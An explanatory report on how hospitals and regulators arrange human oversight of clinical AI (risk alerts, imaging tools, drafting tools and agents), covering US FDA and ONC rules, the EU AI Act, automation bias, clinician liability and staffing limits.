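# Human oversight of clinical AI in hospitals: workflow, staffing, liability and payment

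## Clinical AI in hospitals and the person asked to check it

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to inform, draft or carry out a step in a patient's care. Hospitals use it to estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, to mark suspicious areas on scans, and to write notes and messages. All of this software makes mistakes, and hospitals mostly handle them by having a nurse, doctor or other clinician check the output and decide whether to accept it.

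In 2025, an estimated 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The estimate comes from 2,203 hospitals' answers to an American Hospital Association survey, weighted to represent the country. Predictive AI, which estimates the chance of an event from patient data, was in use at 69% of hospitals, and generative AI, which produces new text, at 77%. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported that, a year earlier, 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI built into the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. That share nearly doubled to 61% in 2025. The 77% figure is higher because it also counts tools that run outside the record.

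### Four kinds of tool

How a person checks a clinical AI depends heavily on the kind of AI. Following one output of each kind from the computer to the patient helps show the differences.

Risk-scoring software calculates a patient's risk from vital signs, laboratory results and other chart entries, updates the score as staff record new data, and sends an alert when the score crosses a set threshold. In the 2025 survey, 70% of hospitals used AI to predict risks for inpatients. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a nurse gets a page at 2 AM because an algorithm has flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient has no fever and looks well, and this is the third sepsis alert of the shift. Someone has to decide in seconds whether to believe it. Overriding the alert takes almost no physical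 effort. The clinician closes it, in some systems picks a reason from a list, and does not order the blood tests or antibiotics that would otherwise follow.

That kind of check misses some errors, because a clinician can override only an alert that fires. Abdelqader and colleagues cite an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a score that hundreds of US hospitals had installed. At one large academic centre, the model raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations but missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. Staff could dismiss the false alarms, but the software did not prompt them to look again at the patients it had missed.

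Imaging tools helped interpret scans and photographs in 55% of hospitals. Some mark a suspicious area on the image, which the radiologist sees while reading the scan, before signing the report. To override the mark, the radiologist leaves the finding out and reports what they see instead. Overriding a tool can take more work than this. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while the AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, but to reject it the endocrinologist must write down the reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a sample, knowing that the patient's treatment will start late if the algorithm was right.

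Other imaging tools change only the order in which scans are read. When a tool flags a suspected clot in the lung, that chest scan moves to the top of the radiologist's list. A person still reads every scan, but nobody approves the new order. The radiologist can reject the suspected clot after opening the scan, but by then the other patients have already been moved down the list and delayed.

Drafting tools use a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. The ambient scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, was the most common use of AI in the 2025 survey, at 73% of hospitals. The clinician sees the draft after the visit, edits it and signs it. At 42% of hospitals, AI also drafts messages for the patient portal, the website or app through which patients write to their care team. A nurse or doctor opens the draft in an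 inbox, then edits and sends it, or deletes it and starts again. Clinicians override these tools by editing, so they seldom make one clear decision to accept or reject a draft. A draft can contain a single wrong sentence among correct ones. It can also leave out something the patient said, which the clinician will notice only by remembering the conversation.

Agents are the newest and least settled kind of clinical AI. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, define agentic AI as systems that plan, coordinate and carry out multi-step workflows across different computer systems. The uses they list, such as referrals, discharge and follow-up, are mostly anticipated. An agent handling a discharge might draw on the chart, book a clinic appointment, send a referral and write to the patient. A nurse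 might see a log of finished actions, or only the cases the agent could not complete. Overriding the agent would then mean stopping the sequence partway or undoing what it has done. The nurse can cancel an appointment but cannot take back a message the patient has already read.

It is unclear how many hospitals run such agents, since none of the 16 specific uses on the 2025 survey form describes one. Mache and colleagues interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany, mostly about what they expected from agents. The interviewees thought agents would relieve them of routine administration but give them more to monitor and verify. They also expected to remain responsible for the actions they handed over. Most of them had not worked with an agent, but the job they predicted differs a good deal from reading a draft before signing it.

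### The terms for checking, and for how it goes wrong

A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve each AI output before it takes effect. In an interview with Michigan Law, Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gave the example of a patient who photographs a lesion on their arm. There is a human in the loop if an AI system flags the lesion and a dermatologist confirms the finding, but not if the system's diagnosis of "precancerous" is final. The software could be identical in both cases, so the term describes how people arrange work around a tool rather than the tool itself.

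A human on the loop monitors the AI as it acts by itself and can step in. The discharge agent would fit this description if a nurse watched its log as it worked. AI is autonomous when its output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the individual case. These categories can overlap, because someone may monitor an autonomous system as a whole without reviewing each case. The queue-changing imaging tool is similarly hard to classify, because a human is in the loop for the diagnosis but not for the order in which images are read.

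An override is a clinician's decision to reject, change or ignore an AI output. A nurse who glances at a score and does not act on it has overridden it, though the computer may have no record of the override.

Checking fails in two main ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong. Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts, including useful ones, because most of them prove unimportant. Reducing both at once is hard because, as Price points out, people who get fairly good answers from a machine over time tend to defer to it. A hospital that makes its alerts rarer and more accurate should see less fatigue, but its staff may become less ready to question a wrong alert.

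Hospitals had alert fatigue before they had machine learning. The diagnostic programs of the 1970s and 1980s, such as MYCIN, used hand-written rules and were separate from the hospital's main systems. Clinicians had to retype the patient's details to use them, which the National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* lists among the reasons they faded from use. Drug-interaction warnings, by contrast, were built into the prescribing software, so doctors couldn't avoid them. When a doctor ordered a medicine, the software compared it with the others on the patient's list and interrupted the order if two of them might interact. Many warnings concerned combinations the doctor had chosen on purpose, or risks too small to matter. Serious warnings looked much like trivial ones, and prescribers got used to clicking past them.

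### Who is supposed to catch the error

The clinician is meant to be one of several safeguards. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) divides the governance of medical AI into central, local and individual levels.

Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handle central governance, and national laboratories that accredit AI products could also do so. Central governance can stop a poor product before any hospital buys it, but it covers some kinds of AI better than others. Toro-Tobon notes that diagnostic AI in radiology falls under medical-device regulation, whereas the risk scores in emergency departments are often developed locally and unregulated, and the generative AI in primary care is often a general-purpose product that no device regulator has reviewed. The tools that have spread fastest are therefore among the least likely to be reviewed centrally.

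Even a thorough central review can miss problems that appear only when an algorithm is used at other hospitals. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, a summary of Price's article, describes his example of an algorithm trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. It performed well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognize features of the first hospital's physical surroundings instead of signs of disease. A regulator that saw only the first hospital's results would have had no reason to object.

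Local governance (a hospital's own selection, testing, monitoring and withdrawal of AI tools) is meant to deal with this. The 2024 edition of the hospital survey asked what share of predictive models each hospital had evaluated on its own patients' data. Among hospitals that used such models, Everson and colleagues found that 65.6% had tested most or all of them for accuracy, 52.9% had tested most or all for bias (worse performance for some groups of patients), and 53.3% monitored most or all after they went live. They found that 46.7% did all three, and 32.6% did none of the three for most of their models. Including hospitals that tested only a few models raises the share that tested for accuracy to 82%. The stricter figures are the better guide here because testing one model doesn't help patients whose care relies on another.

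All of these numbers are self-reported, and they don't measure how good the tests were. A small 2026 survey suggests that quality varies a lot. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reported that 92% of 25 health-system executives said their organisations evaluated outside AI tools before using them, but the evaluations ranged from formal test protocols to limited pilots. There is even less evidence on generative AI. The 2024 questions on testing covered only predictive models, and Richwine and colleagues give no testing figures for 2025. One indirect finding is slightly worrying. Among hospitals that in 2024 either used generative AI or planned to within a year, those that had done all three kinds of evaluation on their predictive models were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be using generative AI already than those that had done only one.

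The clinician in the room is left to catch whatever the regulator and the hospital have missed. Price describes this role as mostly corrective. The clinician is expected to catch errors, adjust for the particular patient, and notice bias. There is good reason to want a person there, since neither a regulator nor a hospital's AI committee can know that a particular patient's fast heart rate comes from a panic attack.

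Other reasons have more to do with convenience. Local testing needs expertise, computing infrastructure and staff, and a small or poorly funded hospital that lacks them has to rely on its clinicians, who are usually short of time too. Regulators also expect clinicians to review a tool's recommendations. And adding a person is an easy answer to almost any complaint about an algorithm, whether about error, bias or unkindness. Price calls this fix "deeply ingrained" and thinks it is a poor one in many situations, because clinicians often lack the time and training it requires.

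Even with more time and training, a clinician would still see the system's outputs one patient at a time. A nurse who gets three sepsis alerts in a night cannot tell from those three whether the model is bad, the hospital has set its threshold too low, or the night was unusual. Finding out would require comparing alerts from many nights with what happened to the patients, which is work for the hospital or the system's developer.

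It is an open question who should provide the human check on clinical AI. The developer could design it into the product, for a regulator to inspect before sale, or the hospital could set aside staff, working hours and authority for it. Some tasks may not need a check. Price observes that a tool built to do an ophthalmologist's work loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to double-check every answer, and the places with most to gain from such a tool are those without an ophthalmologist.

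## The case for building oversight into the product

The first argument for building oversight into the product is that the developer should know better than any buyer where the system fails, because it chose the training data, ran the validation studies and designed the screen where clinicians see the output. The developer can also fix a weak interface once for every customer. If testers see that nurses reading an alert overlook its line about missing laboratory results, the developer can move that line before release.

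Many hospitals would struggle to design good checks on clinical AI. Everson and colleagues found that many do not test or monitor most of the predictive models they already use, which is arguably an easier task. In Europe, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) report in *The EU AI Act* that only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU-commissioned study felt ready for their duties under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The representatives worried about cost and logistics.

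A regulator can also reach more hospitals by regulating software developers than by inspecting wards. In 2024, 99% of US hospitals had a federally certified health record system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). A rule about what certified software must show its users therefore applies in almost every US hospital.

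Research on oversight gives this view some support. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it. It suggests that transparency, explanations and information about uncertainty may be prerequisites for effective oversight. Only the developer can build most of these. But the claim that one test can serve every hospital is more convincing for the interface than for accuracy, because a better interface would not have made Price's pneumonia algorithm work at other hospitals.

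### The FDA's test of independent review

US law mostly encourages developers to make their software reviewable by offering them an exemption. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some clinical decision-support software is not a medical device, so its developer can sell it without FDA review. The agency explains how it applies the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document whose text Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

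1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as chart entries or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about an individual patient.

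An AI tool that reads scans fails the first criterion and remains a device, however well its results are explained. Software that advises patients directly fails the third. The fourth concerns oversight, and the FDA recommends that developers meet it by telling the clinician who the intended users and patients are, what the inputs are, and, in plain language, how the algorithm was developed and validated, including the data and study results. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the particular patient, such as a missing or corrupted laboratory value.

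Two of the FDA's examples show how much this can require. One tool suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and discloses its purpose, its users and a summary of its performance. The tool still fails because the clinician cannot tell which chart entries it considered, whether the training cases resemble their own patients in breast density or ethnicity, or which variables drove the recommendation. The other tool, which ranks approved chemotherapy drugs, passes because it gives the clinician the full reports of the studies behind the ranking, explains how the developer selected them, and identifies those that best match the patient. An oncologist with enough time could follow the reasoning from the studies to the ranking.

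Many machine-learning systems provide no such chain of reasoning. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned developers that the less clinicians can see of how software reaches its conclusions, the more likely the FDA is to treat it as a device.

The FDA treats software for urgent decisions, such as an alert for sepsis or stroke, as a medical device. It reasons that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, and that urgency makes automation bias worse. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. The agency therefore regulates the software itself instead of relying on the clinician's review, though locally developed risk scores are often not regulated this way.

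The FDA published a revised version of the guidance on January 6, 2026, without inviting public comment, and replaced it with another on January 29. Under the 2022 version, a tool was a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a specific disease (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). The FDA still does not accept that a single directive meets the third criterion. But where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, it now exercises "enforcement discretion", meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device rules.

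In its examples, the FDA would not regulate a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, or a score for the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant. The agency would regulate the cardiovascular tool if the tool predicted an event within the next 24 hours or added genetic data with no established relevance. Developers have to guess where the cutoff falls between a day and three months. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists "time critical" and "clinically appropriate" among the terms that the FDA left undefined.

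The revision also lets developers disclose less detail. They can summarise their general approach and put the information most relevant to the decision first, to avoid overloading the reader. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to suit companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. It could help clinicians too, since a doctor is more likely to read half a page than a technical manual. The change on single recommendations is harder to defend as an aid to oversight, because a clinician given a list of options can at least see that there is a choice to make.

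The FDA has moved its discussion of automation bias and urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, which makes little practical difference because urgent tools already counted as devices. It has given less help to developers of generative AI. Covington found that the January 6 text did not address AI, including how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria. The January 29 text mentions "AI/ML techniques" as one approach that a developer might summarise. In one example, close to the drafting tools that hospitals use, the FDA would not enforce the device rules against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a report summary with a diagnostic recommendation, if a professional reviews, revises and finalises it.

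### The label on predictive tools in health records

A second US rule, HTI-1, required disclosure for many predictive tools, whether or not the FDA regulated them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that runs the certification programme for health record software, issued it in December 2023. The rule covered software that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation or similar output, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* (2025).

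From January 2025, certified software that offered such a tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, its training data, its performance, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language version on the screen, by drilling down or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The California Attorney General (2026) likened the resulting "model card" to a nutrition label. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

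ONC is now abolishing these duties through a rule called HTI-5, which it proposed in December 2025 and published in final form on October 28, 2026. From December 28, 2026, certified developers will no longer have to supply the source attributes, let users modify them or carry out the risk management, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). The rule also weakens the duty to test interfaces. Under a criterion called safety-enhanced design, developers had to run usability tests on certain finished functions and report the results. They will now only have to attest that they meet the criterion, which removes an outside check on the interface testing that the product view depends on.

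ONC argues that the labels did not help, citing developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to National Law Review. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC's earlier reason was a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-system developers, welcomed the final rule in general terms. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

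The developers' reports of low readership deserve some weight, because an unread label can't help anyone catch errors. But these companies bore the cost of producing the labels, and bedside clinicians may not have been the right readers to judge them by. A nurse answering a sepsis page at 2 AM has no use for a description of training data. That description is useful to the people who decide whether to switch the tool on, and ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) shows that the regulation reserved that step for "a limited set of identified users". Low readership on the wards is therefore weak evidence about whether those few people found the labels useful.

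### What Article 14 asks of developers

The EU has made oversight a design requirement. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which Dennstädt and colleagues say include most clinical AI, including diagnostic imaging, decision support and triage. Developers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The developer can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

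The article then lists what the person assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The list is easier to follow when applied to an example from Gaube and colleagues, a tool that marks suspected bleeding on head CT scans and gives a probability for each.

- **Understand its capacities and limits.** The radiologist should know which scans the tool reads badly, and be able to notice when it starts behaving oddly.
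- **Stay aware of automation bias.** The developer might warn of it in the training material, or hide the marks until the radiologist has looked at the scan unaided. The article does not prescribe a method.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** A probability of 0.7 is of little use to a radiologist who doesn't know how often bleeding is present at that score.
- **Disregard, override or reverse the output.** The radiologist can also decide not to use the tool for a particular patient.
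- **Intervene or stop the system.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring it to a halt in a safe state. If the tool also reorders the reading list, a safe state might mean going back to the usual order.

Article 14 requires these abilities but does not require anyone to approve each output, so a human on the loop could satisfy it for some systems. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign people with the competence, training and authority to do this work.

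None of this applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For most of 2027, the American labels will be gone and Article 14 will not have started, so medical-device law will be the main product regulation in both the US and the EU.

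### The features and the errors they target

Developers can respond to these rules with a fairly small set of features. Some come directly from a legal text, and others are common design choices that serve the same purpose.

| Feature | Error it targets | Basis in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the inputs or image areas behind an output | A plausible answer reached for a bad reason | FDA's fourth criterion; Article 14 on interpreting outputs |
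| Confidence score | A weak guess that looks like a firm finding | Indirect: FDA's advice to show unknowns; Article 14 on interpreting outputs |
| Abstention, in which the system gives no answer | An output based on missing data, or for a type of patient absent from the training data | No explicit duty; goes further than the FDA's advice to show missing inputs |
| Accept and reject buttons | A wrong output that the clinician has noticed | Article 14 on disregarding and overriding |
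| Required reason for a decision | A careless click, or a fault that many users keep meeting | No explicit duty |
| Stop control | A fault that spreads through further steps or patients | Article 14 on stopping the system |
| Log of outputs and responses | A pattern that no single case reveals | Logging duties elsewhere in the AI Act |

The first three help a clinician notice an error. An explanation might have exposed the pneumonia algorithm's flaw if it had highlighted something outside the lungs. A confidence score helps only if it is calibrated, so that findings marked 90% likely are right about nine times in ten. Abstention does not depend on the clinician's attention, but a system that frequently abstains returns much of the work to clinicians.

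The buttons and the stop control help only after someone notices a problem. They also work better for alerts than for drafted notes, which clinicians correct by editing, or for agents, whose finished actions may be impossible to undo.

Requiring clinicians to give reasons can help or harm oversight, depending on which decisions the developer requires them for. Akin Gump lists the ability to override a tool with appropriate documentation among the things that increase physicians' trust in it. Yet if rejecting an output takes a written justification and accepting it takes one click, as it did for Toro-Tobon's endocrinologist, the design favours acceptance.

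Most of these features do not help patients whom a sepsis model misses. A log can help with those cases if someone checks it against later outcomes. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of work systemic oversight and distinguish it from correcting single outputs in real time.

### Time, authority and a hidden basis

The main objection to building oversight into the product is that a reject button doesn't give clinicians the time or authority to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Even good features may go unused or fail to help. The Regulatory Review notes research in which clinicians often failed to identify flawed or biased models even when they had explanatory tools.

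The FDA's own examples show the limits of a product rule. In the chemotherapy example, the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. A developer can write that expectation into the product's intended use but can't give the clinician more time. The same software might work well in a weekly cancer meeting but be nearly impossible to check in a crowded clinic. A product rule also can't give staff the authority to act on their judgment. If hospital policy requires a senior doctor's approval to depart from the sepsis protocol, a nurse who presses "reject" only records a disagreement.

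Defenders of the product view can accept all this and still reply that hospitals cannot oversee a product if they cannot see the basis for its recommendations. Even a hospital with an excellent AI committee and plenty of staff could not tell whether the mammogram tool's 100,000 training cases resembled its own patients. It could compare the tool's recommendations with later outcomes without knowing how the tool works, but that takes time and many cases. The reply is hard to answer when a doctor is treating an individual patient, because comparing outcomes does not show whether the tool has overlooked something in that patient's chart.

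Once the federal labels end, hospitals that want the same information will have to obtain it through their contracts, and Legal 500 advises them to review their licence and service agreements. Commenters on ONC's proposal warned that the dropped functions could return as optional modules or premium features. ONC answered that customers probably pay for them already and may now see the price separately. A large health system can make disclosure a condition of purchase, but small hospitals have less bargaining power and are also the least able to make up for missing information with their own tests.

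## The case for building oversight into the hospital

A hospital that gets full disclosure from a developer still has to decide who will read it, when they will have time to use it, and what they may do about a bad output. Supporters of building oversight into the hospital therefore argue that a clinician's check protects patients only if the hospital makes checking possible, and that good software cannot make up for a hospital that doesn't.

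Researchers seem to have paid more attention to the software than to how hospitals organise oversight. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 papers, found that 24 proposed explainability as a safeguard, 14 proposed better training for clinicians, and 11 proposed ways to contest or override an output. Only six proposed governance frameworks covering roles, escalation pathways and regulatory requirements. These counts don't show which safeguards work.

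### Four conditions for a working check

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out the argument in a 2026 commentary in npj Digital Medicine. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they argue that human judgment works as a safeguard only if clinicians know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and can intervene in practice. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, calls these conditions epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

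According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a clinician overseeing an AI system needs to understand its intended use and the ways it fails, and needs access to the underlying clinical information. A nurse who hasn't been told how many cases a sepsis model misses might be reassured when it raises no alert. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, add that oversight requires epistemic independence. A doctor who reads an AI summary instead of the chart lacks this because they have nothing to compare the summary with.

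The second condition is better called "cognitive space" than "time", since a free minute is of little use to a doctor who is keeping track of four other patients. Without this space, a doctor with 30 drafted messages to clear before going home may check little more than whether they read smoothly. The ward can still look well supervised from outside, because every draft is signed and every alert gets a response. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) point out in *From model failure to system harm* that even a technically correct recommendation can cause harm if the hospital has shifted the work of verifying it to clinicians who lack the time or authority to do it.

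Authority means that staff can act when they disagree with an AI tool. A discharge tool might mark a patient as ready to go home when a junior doctor thinks the patient is too frail. If the bed manager has already promised the bed to someone else, the doctor may be formally allowed to object but still expect trouble for it.

A person can also have the authority to intervene without the practical ability to do so. A pharmacist may be allowed to cancel an order placed by an AI agent, but the patient may already have taken the dose. Mache and colleagues suggest that clinicians overseeing agents may need to see the system's current state, the actions it has taken, its planned next steps, and the conditions for escalating, intervening or stopping. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to proceed safely when the system is unavailable. If a ward no longer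 scores risk by hand, it will lose its early warnings when it switches off a faulty model.

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to build the four conditions into every stage of a tool's life, from procurement and deployment through monitoring and decommissioning. This makes sense because a hospital can secure some of them only at certain times. It has the most power to demand information before it signs the contract. Before the tool goes live, the hospital has to decide who reviews which outputs and who covers when that person is away. Later, as the number of alerts grows, it needs to check that reviewers still have enough time. Before withdrawing the tool, it has to make sure staff can work without it.

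Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest that a hospital could check some of this by measuring how often staff follow wrong advice, how long they spend verifying outputs, and how many outputs nobody resolves. A named workflow owner and clinical leaders would share responsibility for the results. If the burden exceeded the limit the hospital had set, they would redesign the work or restrict the tool.

### The thyroid nodule and the doctor as guarantor

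Writing in the BMJ in May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinician review is shifting responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe. They write that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them. (Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not itself require approval of each output.) In their view, this approach assumes that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can also detect and correct the errors of complex systems, which would make clinicians the final guarantors of those systems' safety.

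Their case of the endocrinologist and the flagged thyroid nodule shows how responsibility shifts. If she accepts the flag, most of the burden falls on the patient, who may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to do the paperwork and may also be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool was right. The developer doesn't have to do anything in either case. A doctor protecting her own interests would probably accept more flags than her clinical judgment supported.

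Accepting the flag also carries some risk for her. Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that protects health professionals, warns that clinicians who follow an inappropriate recommendation could become the "liability sink" (reported in Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*). This narrows the difference in risk between her two choices, but a missed cancer still seems more likely to lead to a claim than a needless biopsy.

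The endocrinologist has examined the patient and has the authority to decide, but she may not know how often the tool is wrong about cysts, or whether her employer will support a well-reasoned override. The hospital could help by testing the tool on past nodules with known diagnoses, arranging quick second opinions, and committing in writing to support documented overrides. She would still be expected to catch the tool's errors during a clinic, and Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to relying on doctors in this way. Their objection implies that developers should take back some of the responsibility, however well the hospital supports its doctors.

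### Harms that a single reviewer cannot see

In a June 2026 Lancet Viewpoint, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues criticized human review more broadly. Their summary, reproduced in *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), describes it as symbolic reassurance more than real protection. They give three connected reasons why it fails.

One argument for oversight is that AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an algorithm that used health spending as a proxy for medical need and systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. A nurse looking at one patient's score would have had little reason to question it, because the bias was visible only across many patients.

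Another argument is that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer misses intersectional harms, which affect people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. A tool could perform acceptably for women as a whole and for Black patients as a whole, but poorly for Black women. A clinician who saw few Black women would be unlikely to notice the error, and might share the assumptions behind it.

The last reason is closer to the concerns of van de Sande and colleagues. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints reduce review to "superficial reviews and cursory approvals". More time and clearer authority would ease those constraints, but would do much less to address a bias spread across thousands of patients.

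The Viewpoint proposes three remedies:

- Clinicians would treat AI as one voice in their deliberations, an approach it calls co-reasoning.
- Communities would own part of the governance and have the authority to suspend harmful systems.
- Liability would move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

The proposals draw partly on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that everyone who contributes to a structural injustice shares responsibility for changing it, even if none of them did anything wrong.

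Co-reasoning seems the weakest of these remedies, because discussing an AI's recommendation takes more time than approving it, and the Viewpoint itself argues that clinicians don't have that time. Community governance suits the problem it addresses better, because a community body could look for harms across a whole population and would have less reason than the hospital to defend a tool the hospital had bought. But it would need results broken down by patient group, which hospitals can't supply if they don't test their tools for bias.

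All three groups reject the idea that a clinician's presence is enough, but they would probably handle the thyroid tool differently. Van de Sande and colleagues would give the endocrinologist what she needs to challenge it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues would not want the patient's safety to depend on whether she challenges it. Abulibdeh and colleagues would also ask which patients the tool wrongly flags, who has the power to suspend it, and why the doctor should carry the liability for it. A hospital could act on all of these concerns, but each would lead it to spend on different things.

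### What Article 26 asks of hospitals

EU law makes part of the organisational argument a legal duty. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Dennstädt and colleagues add that the hospital must follow the developer's instructions, ensure that input data are representative, monitor the system and keep logs. They recommend a 10-step plan that starts with an overall strategy, ends with ongoing compliance, and includes risk assessment, technical validation at the hospital's own site and integration into clinical work.

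Article 26 only partly covers the four conditions. Competence and training correspond to knowledge, and authority appears in both lists. The practical ability to intervene depends heavily on the stop and override functions that Article 14 requires developers to provide. Time is not listed. It could count as "necessary support", but the phrase does not specify how much support is necessary. It is unclear whether a hospital would satisfy the law if it appointed a well-trained doctor as overseer and gave her authority on paper, but left her clinic list as full as before.

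*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* observes that the Act does not regulate clinicians directly, but involves them as the people hospitals assign to oversight. This puts the clinician in the awkward position of being accountable for overseeing a system that the developer designed and the hospital deployed, under instructions that the clinician cannot independently verify and that the hospital often cannot verify either.

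The Omnibus postponed high-risk duties, including those in Article 26. In June 2026, before the postponement, Dennstädt and colleagues urged hospitals to start training early because clinicians cannot oversee or override a system without understanding its limits. Their reason still holds because hospitals already use these tools.

### Cost and hospitals with few staff

To supply the four conditions, the hospital has to pay for training, local tests and, above all, the hours clinicians spend checking. Supporters can reply that hospitals already pay for the time clinicians take from other work to check outputs, but leave it out of the AI budget. This is only partly convincing, because if clinicians currently glance at an output for a few seconds, a proper check is a new expense and could use up the time the tool was meant to save.

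Not every output needs the same check. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that the intensity of oversight should match the clinical risk. Administrative tasks might need only an audit afterwards, while diagnostic, therapeutic or executable decisions need stronger controls beforehand. This would lower the cost of oversight considerably, but the categories are not always clear. For example, drafting a message to a patient may seem administrative, but a wrong dose in that message could harm the patient.

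Human oversight is harder to provide in hospitals with few staff. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that clinicians in many low- and middle-income countries care for very large numbers of patients. They call oversight that depends on continuous human availability "structurally unrealistic" in those settings and warn that it may even increase risk.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania and comparable settings, where radiologists are scarce and software reads chest X-rays. The software's main selling point is that it works without trained human readers. Patients may receive a result that no clinician has reviewed. They are not told that AI read the X-ray, and they have no formal way to ask a person to check the result. Brown and Yamoah still want human override to be a structural requirement, but it is hard to see who would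 override the software at a site where no one is trained to read the X-ray.

A supporter of hospital-based oversight could answer that an understaffed hospital should run fewer tools, or only those whose mistakes are easy to reverse, and should at least stop counting a rushed signature as a safeguard. This advice is reasonable when the alternative to the tool is a competent clinician. The argument for hospital-based oversight is weakest when the alternative is no diagnosis at all, because the advice is then much less helpful.

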